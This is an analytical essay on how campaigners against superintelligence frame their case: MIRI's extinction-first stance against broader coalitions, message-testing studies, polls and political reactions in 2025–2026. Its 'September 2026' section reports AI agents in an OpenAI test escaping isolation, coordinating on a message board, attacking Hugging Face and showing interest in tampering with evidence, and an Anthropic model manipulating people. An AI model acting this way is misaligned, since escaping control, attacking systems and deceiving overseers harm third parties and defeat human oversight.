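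The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no earlier open letter about AI safety had a broader group of signers.

The Future of Life Institute widened the message further with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is dated to a January meeting in New Orleans and came out in March. It has 33 principles under five headings, and signers agree only with their "spirit". One principle repeats the Statement's ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Others would prevent AI monopolies, require companies to test whether chatbots make users more suicidal, deny AI legal personhood, and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. The word "extinction" doesn't appear. The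 preamble is about a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of 42 organisations that support it. They include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI and PauseAI also support it, although both campaign against superintelligence largely because they fear extinction. They evidently don't think that signing means hiding this.

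A coalition like this can draw on worries people already have. An actor who expects a machine to take her work, or a parent who distrusts chatbots, doesn't have to follow MIRI's reasoning about training and goals before supporting a ban. The ban also doesn't have to wait until experts agree on the chance of extinction. For example, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, but that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

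There is also a moral argument for leading with disempowerment, because it would be a terrible wrong for people to permanently lose the power to govern themselves, even if the machines kept everyone alive and comfortable. A campaign against disempowerment also doesn't have to show that an AI that defeated humanity would kill everyone, which is one of the less secure steps in MIRI's argument.

Humans might also lose power without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human work and judgement, that dependence weakens. A company that keeps humans in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. Changes in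 one area make changes in the others harder to resist, until people can no longer reverse them.

A campaign that asks only for a ban on superintelligence might not prevent this slower danger, because less capable AI could be enough to cause it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, companies could go on replacing workers with existing models. Several principles in the Declaration address the slower danger, including those against concentrated power, "enfeeblement" and irreversible "societal lock-in", but they are far vaguer than MIRI's limits on chips and training runs.

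### What MIRI accepts and what it refuses

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that the other harms are real. In the supplement, Soares describes job loss and bioterrorism as issues in their own right, and grants that campaigners may win more support for action on superintelligence by showing where the problems overlap. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he adds that people can be both courageous and polite. A campaigner can tell a senator what they believe, say that the senator needn't agree, and offer to work together in the meantime where their interests overlap. But Soares thinks people who fear extinction shouldn't hide that it is their main reason for concern. He argues that society won't stop a "reckless suicide race" if it doesn't know that one is happening.

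This leaves much room for coalitions, and Soares has joined one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists him among the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence. Mowshowitz says Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". It is unclear whether Yudkowsky signed. MIRI is not among the 42 organisations on the Declaration's website, and no comment on the Declaration from MIRI, Yudkowsky or Soares has been found. Their opinion of it can't be inferred from this, since groups leave letters unsigned for many reasons.

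In its latest advertising, MIRI even uses an argument that would suit the coalition. In November 2026 it launched a campaign about extinction, with a film intended for cinemas and outdoor ads planned in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a comment thread on LessWrong, quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". This argument from consent is close to the Statement's condition of public buy-in, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely could still accept it.

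The same commenter doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. Viewers learn that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another reader thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. Still, a short film has room for MIRI's conclusion but very little of the argument behind it, while campaigners who talk about jobs have less to explain.

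### Whether the reason shapes the law

In its 2024 plan, MIRI wrote that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Politicians usually compromise, and most worries about AI allow for it. A legislator worried about jobs may settle for money to retrain workers, and one worried about children may settle for an age limit. Both could be satisfied while the companies kept working towards superintelligence.

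The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is evidence against the "only if", at least for public demands, because it shows that a longer list of reasons doesn't have to produce a weaker demand. It put extinction last on its list and demanded a prohibition, whereas the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 named extinction but proposed no policy.

But signing a statement is easy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need some global body with the power to stop everyone. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a campaign's opening demand, but MIRI is more concerned with what comes later, when governments would have to inspect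 data centres, forbid some kinds of research and perhaps use force against a country that refused. Supporters who joined to protect jobs or dignity may decide that these measures go too far, since it would be very hard to justify an attack on a foreign data centre as a way to protect jobs.

The two sides already mean different things by an "off switch". The Declaration means a mechanism in each powerful AI system that lets its operators shut the system down promptly. MIRI means a way for governments to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. A switch in the system may be enough for a chatbot that harms children, but if MIRI is right, a misaligned superintelligence would keep its operators from ever using the switch.

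### Whether a halt should ever end

MIRI would end the halt once someone has solved the alignment problem. The Statement instead requires public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. The public might not agree even if alignment were solved, because people who object to machines replacing humans might object just as much to machines that do it safely. MIRI also has reason to distrust the consensus condition, since Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans can tell which solutions to alignment are right. If they can't, a broad consensus could be mistaken.

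A law might set an easier condition than either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A citizen's petition for the bill, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until safety standards are in place. If that description is accurate, the pause could end long before anyone solves alignment.

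Ball objected to the clause that would let the ban end, "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under that rule. He told defenders of the Statement that he would have kept quiet if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

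The philosopher Émile Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and argues that nobody could control one for long. Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of misleading readers by including posthuman successors, such as minds that run on computers, in the "humanity" they want to save. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving any such successors, and claims that they care only about final extinction.

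Most of the evidence comes from Yudkowsky's conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't concern him, but that he worried "the organism won't be better". In another exchange he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun. He added that people don't face this choice, which is the closest he comes to a reply in the material Torres quotes.

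Parts of the accusation fail. Torres claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible, which is hard to reconcile with their support for a halt that could last decades. They haven't hidden their long-term hope either, since Torres quotes it from MIRI's own 2024 plan. And which successors to humanity Yudkowsky would prefer has no bearing on whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. But the objection does hurt a campaign that emphasises its candour so heavily. People who support a halt because they want humans to stay as they are would surely like to know that its leading advocates hope for something else.

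The Declaration's religious and conservative signers may be among those people. In the Declaration's preamble, the Future of Life Institute condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Many of those signers would probably see the mental enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for as altering humanity. The disagreement would arise during the halt, because Yudkowsky and Soares want to use that time for the enhancement.

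## Evidence on how the public and politicians respond

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this dispute, in which some people see an extinction-first message, others see a broad-coalition message, and both groups are asked whether they support a halt. Researchers and pollsters have mostly measured related things, such as how worried people are or which sentence would get them to sign a petition.

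### Tests of messages

The most direct evidence against MIRI's approach is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want to know why the same warnings don't move most other people.

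A survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in saying that it did worst in every demographic group.

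The test didn't measure support for a halt or tie the messages to a particular policy, so someone moved by a message about jobs may not want a halt at all. The scores are also relative, so one theme would come first and another last even if all six would move people, or none would. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Even the result for jobs is less useful than it looks, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

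Trippenbach and colleagues say messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, though they acknowledge inferring this from research on other subjects. They hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They also warn that such a campaign could stall at parental controls for chatbots. Soares makes a similar complaint about indirect messages. Even the measures Trippenbach and colleagues hope for fall well short of a halt.

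Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing.

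The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That effect was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment.

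This finding is good for MIRI, which can apparently warn of extinction without making people care less about jobs or deepfakes. It is equally good for a coalition that lists all of these concerns together. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

### How readers received the book

Soares's evidence that bluntness works is mostly about the book. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and another had no time.

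He acknowledges that the wider set of endorsements was selective. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Readers with a remote personal connection to the project were much more enthusiastic. There is no overall response rate, because the table of whom the team had asked "quickly devolved into chaos". Praising a book is also easier than supporting the treaty it proposes. Still, five out of seven is hard to reconcile with the idea that security experts stop listening once someone mentions extinction.

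The book's sales are weaker evidence, because its ranking partly reflects how well MIRI's existing supporters organised. Yudkowsky and colleagues call it an "instant bestseller", but Soares had urged sympathetic readers to pre-order it so that it would reach the bestseller lists.

Reviews were mixed. The reviewer in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, took the book to claim that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or make it obsolete, within a decade. This academic reader took away a firmer forecast than the book's title makes, since the title is conditional and gives no date. The founders of Mechanize attacked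 the book in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, choosing it because it "comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom".

The book doesn't seem to have kept extinction in the public conversation. In early 2026 Soares appeared on a podcast episode titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* According to its introduction, people had moved on after the alarm of 2023 and begun using AI to plan their children's birthday parties.

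### September 2026

The discussion resumed suddenly when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked there for four months after three years at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views within a week, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

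Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon with an estimate of over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took this for a terrible blunder, or for fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Others doubted Coxon's expertise. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so sure after "six weeks on the job", which understates Coxon's experience by years.

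Researchers had long discussed such odds, but Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, and that people outside the labs increasingly took the figure as a safety warning. If so, campaigners can frighten people with a 10% estimate and don't need MIRI's estimate of more than 90%.

This warning spread much further than the earlier ones, and The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) suggests that this was because the summer's incidents with AI agents had made it believable. The best known took place during an OpenAI test in July. According to the investigators' findings, as summarised on MIRI's campaign site *Do not accept*, OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart from each other and from the internet, but they set up a message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They got their code running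 on its servers, and one in five showed interest in tampering with evidence. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model manipulated people instead of computers.

The incidents alone can't explain the panic. OpenAI disclosed the attack at the end of July, and outside investigators showed in late August that it was worse than the company had implied, yet the panic began only with Coxon's post in September. Insider testimony alone isn't enough either, because the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and the public lost interest. It may matter that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, which makes him harder to accuse of marketing than a chief executive.

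MIRI's groundwork looks like the weakest explanation of the timing, since the book had been out for a year. It could still have mattered indirectly. Yudkowsky spent two decades spreading this fear among the people who now work on AI, including some of the insiders the public finally heard. That influence is plausible but would be very hard to measure.

The most likely explanation is that the agents made the danger easy to picture and an insider then described it plainly. This would fit the theory behind the 2025 message test. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to dangers they can connect with something real. They say the 1983 film *The Day After* could change minds about nuclear war because viewers knew about Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, a message about extinction might do better now than it did in October 2025.

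Yudkowsky and Soares published their anniversary post, "One Year Closer", a week after Coxon resigned. It briefly mentions the book's admirers, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, then recaps the year in AI, including swarms of agents that debated, chose leaders and investigated "their own mortality". Yudkowsky and colleagues also offered 1,000 free copies of the e-book because "we need all hands on deck". The post gives much more space to the agents than to the book's reception, and the agents probably did more to support the book's argument that year than its reviews or sales did.

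### Worried, but mostly in favour of slowing down

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that most Americans in a POLITICO poll thought AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's post, so the results may reflect a peak in concern.

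Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. An anecdote in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) contrasts with these figures. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. The audience at such a talk is not typical of the public, but a broad coalition would want these people. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that helps AI companies.

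Many Americans are concerned about human survival, but only a minority want AI development to stop. When Quinnipiac University asked what AI companies in the United States should do, 30% of adults wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 43% of adults must therefore be concerned about human survival but have chosen an option other than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

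MIRI could fairly reply that the question covered only American companies, unlike its own proposal. Some respondents may have rejected stopping because they expected China to carry on. But the 30% chose a softer measure than MIRI's, since companies could start again once somebody could evaluate their systems.

The Future of Life Institute got a higher figure in October 2025 without relying on an extinction message. In its poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for nearly this position and chose the wording. The 64% also combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe. The gap between 64% and 30% is a reason not to rely on either number as a measure of support for a treaty.

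Other answers support a broader message. When Quinnipiac University asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March despite a month of headlines about extinction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People seem to separate these worries less sharply than the campaigners do.

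### What politicians did

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said that Congress and the Trump administration were not taking the risks seriously enough. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% to 29%), according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

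"Guardrails" is a vague term. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. A politician could satisfy nearly all of them without backing anything close to a halt.

In mid-2025 Soares reported that some members of Congress had praised the book privately but would not yet endorse it publicly. The following January, Representative Brad Sherman held it up in the chambers of Congress. By September, Bernie Sanders had proposed his ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and had formed an unlikely alliance with Steve Bannon on the subject. By December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, according to a Guardian report featured on ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page that opens with extinction.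 This is decent evidence that politicians can discuss extinction without ruining their careers, though regulating AI is a much smaller demand than banning superintelligence.

The opponents are harder to explain with MIRI's theory. In September Donald Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", and he and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that a slowdown would let China get ahead. They were responding to a debate in which people constantly used the word "extinction". J.D. Vance had made the same argument more thoughtfully in 2025, soon after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the American government could pause if that seemed to be happening, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem. But Vance wanted to know what would stop China,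 and the answer depends more on a workable treaty than on how boldly campaigners name the danger or which harm they mention first.

### "Do not accept"

MIRI's November campaign addresses that difficulty more directly than its film might suggest. The website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It lists five things AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. The fifth is that "we can't stop, because someone else might build it first", and MIRI answers it with a video about a treaty and sources on nuclear arms control. Visitors can then add their names to say they do not accept.

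MIRI wants others to lead with extinction, but its own list puts extinction fourth. The list begins with AIs that are already escaping control, with the attack on Hugging Face as the example, followed by the companies' poor understanding of their own systems and their broken safety promises. Readers therefore start with something that has already happened. This is roughly what the message researchers recommended, although they would use jobs and children rather than rogue agents.

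The site supports its claim that AI "will very likely kill everyone" mainly with expert statements and the POLITICO poll. The commenter rcc, who criticised the film for not linking superintelligence to extinction, added that the website doesn't define "superintelligence" either, and that some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for ordinary AI. rcc didn't object to an emotional appeal, but thought it should be about what MIRI wants people to oppose.

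Another reader replied that any advertising was better than none, because without adverts people infer that few really care. This reader argued that after the summer's news, many viewers could make the connection themselves: companies are building something smarter than people, and it doesn't always do what they want. That may be true of viewers who followed the story, but as rcc pointed out, many others know AI mainly from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes.
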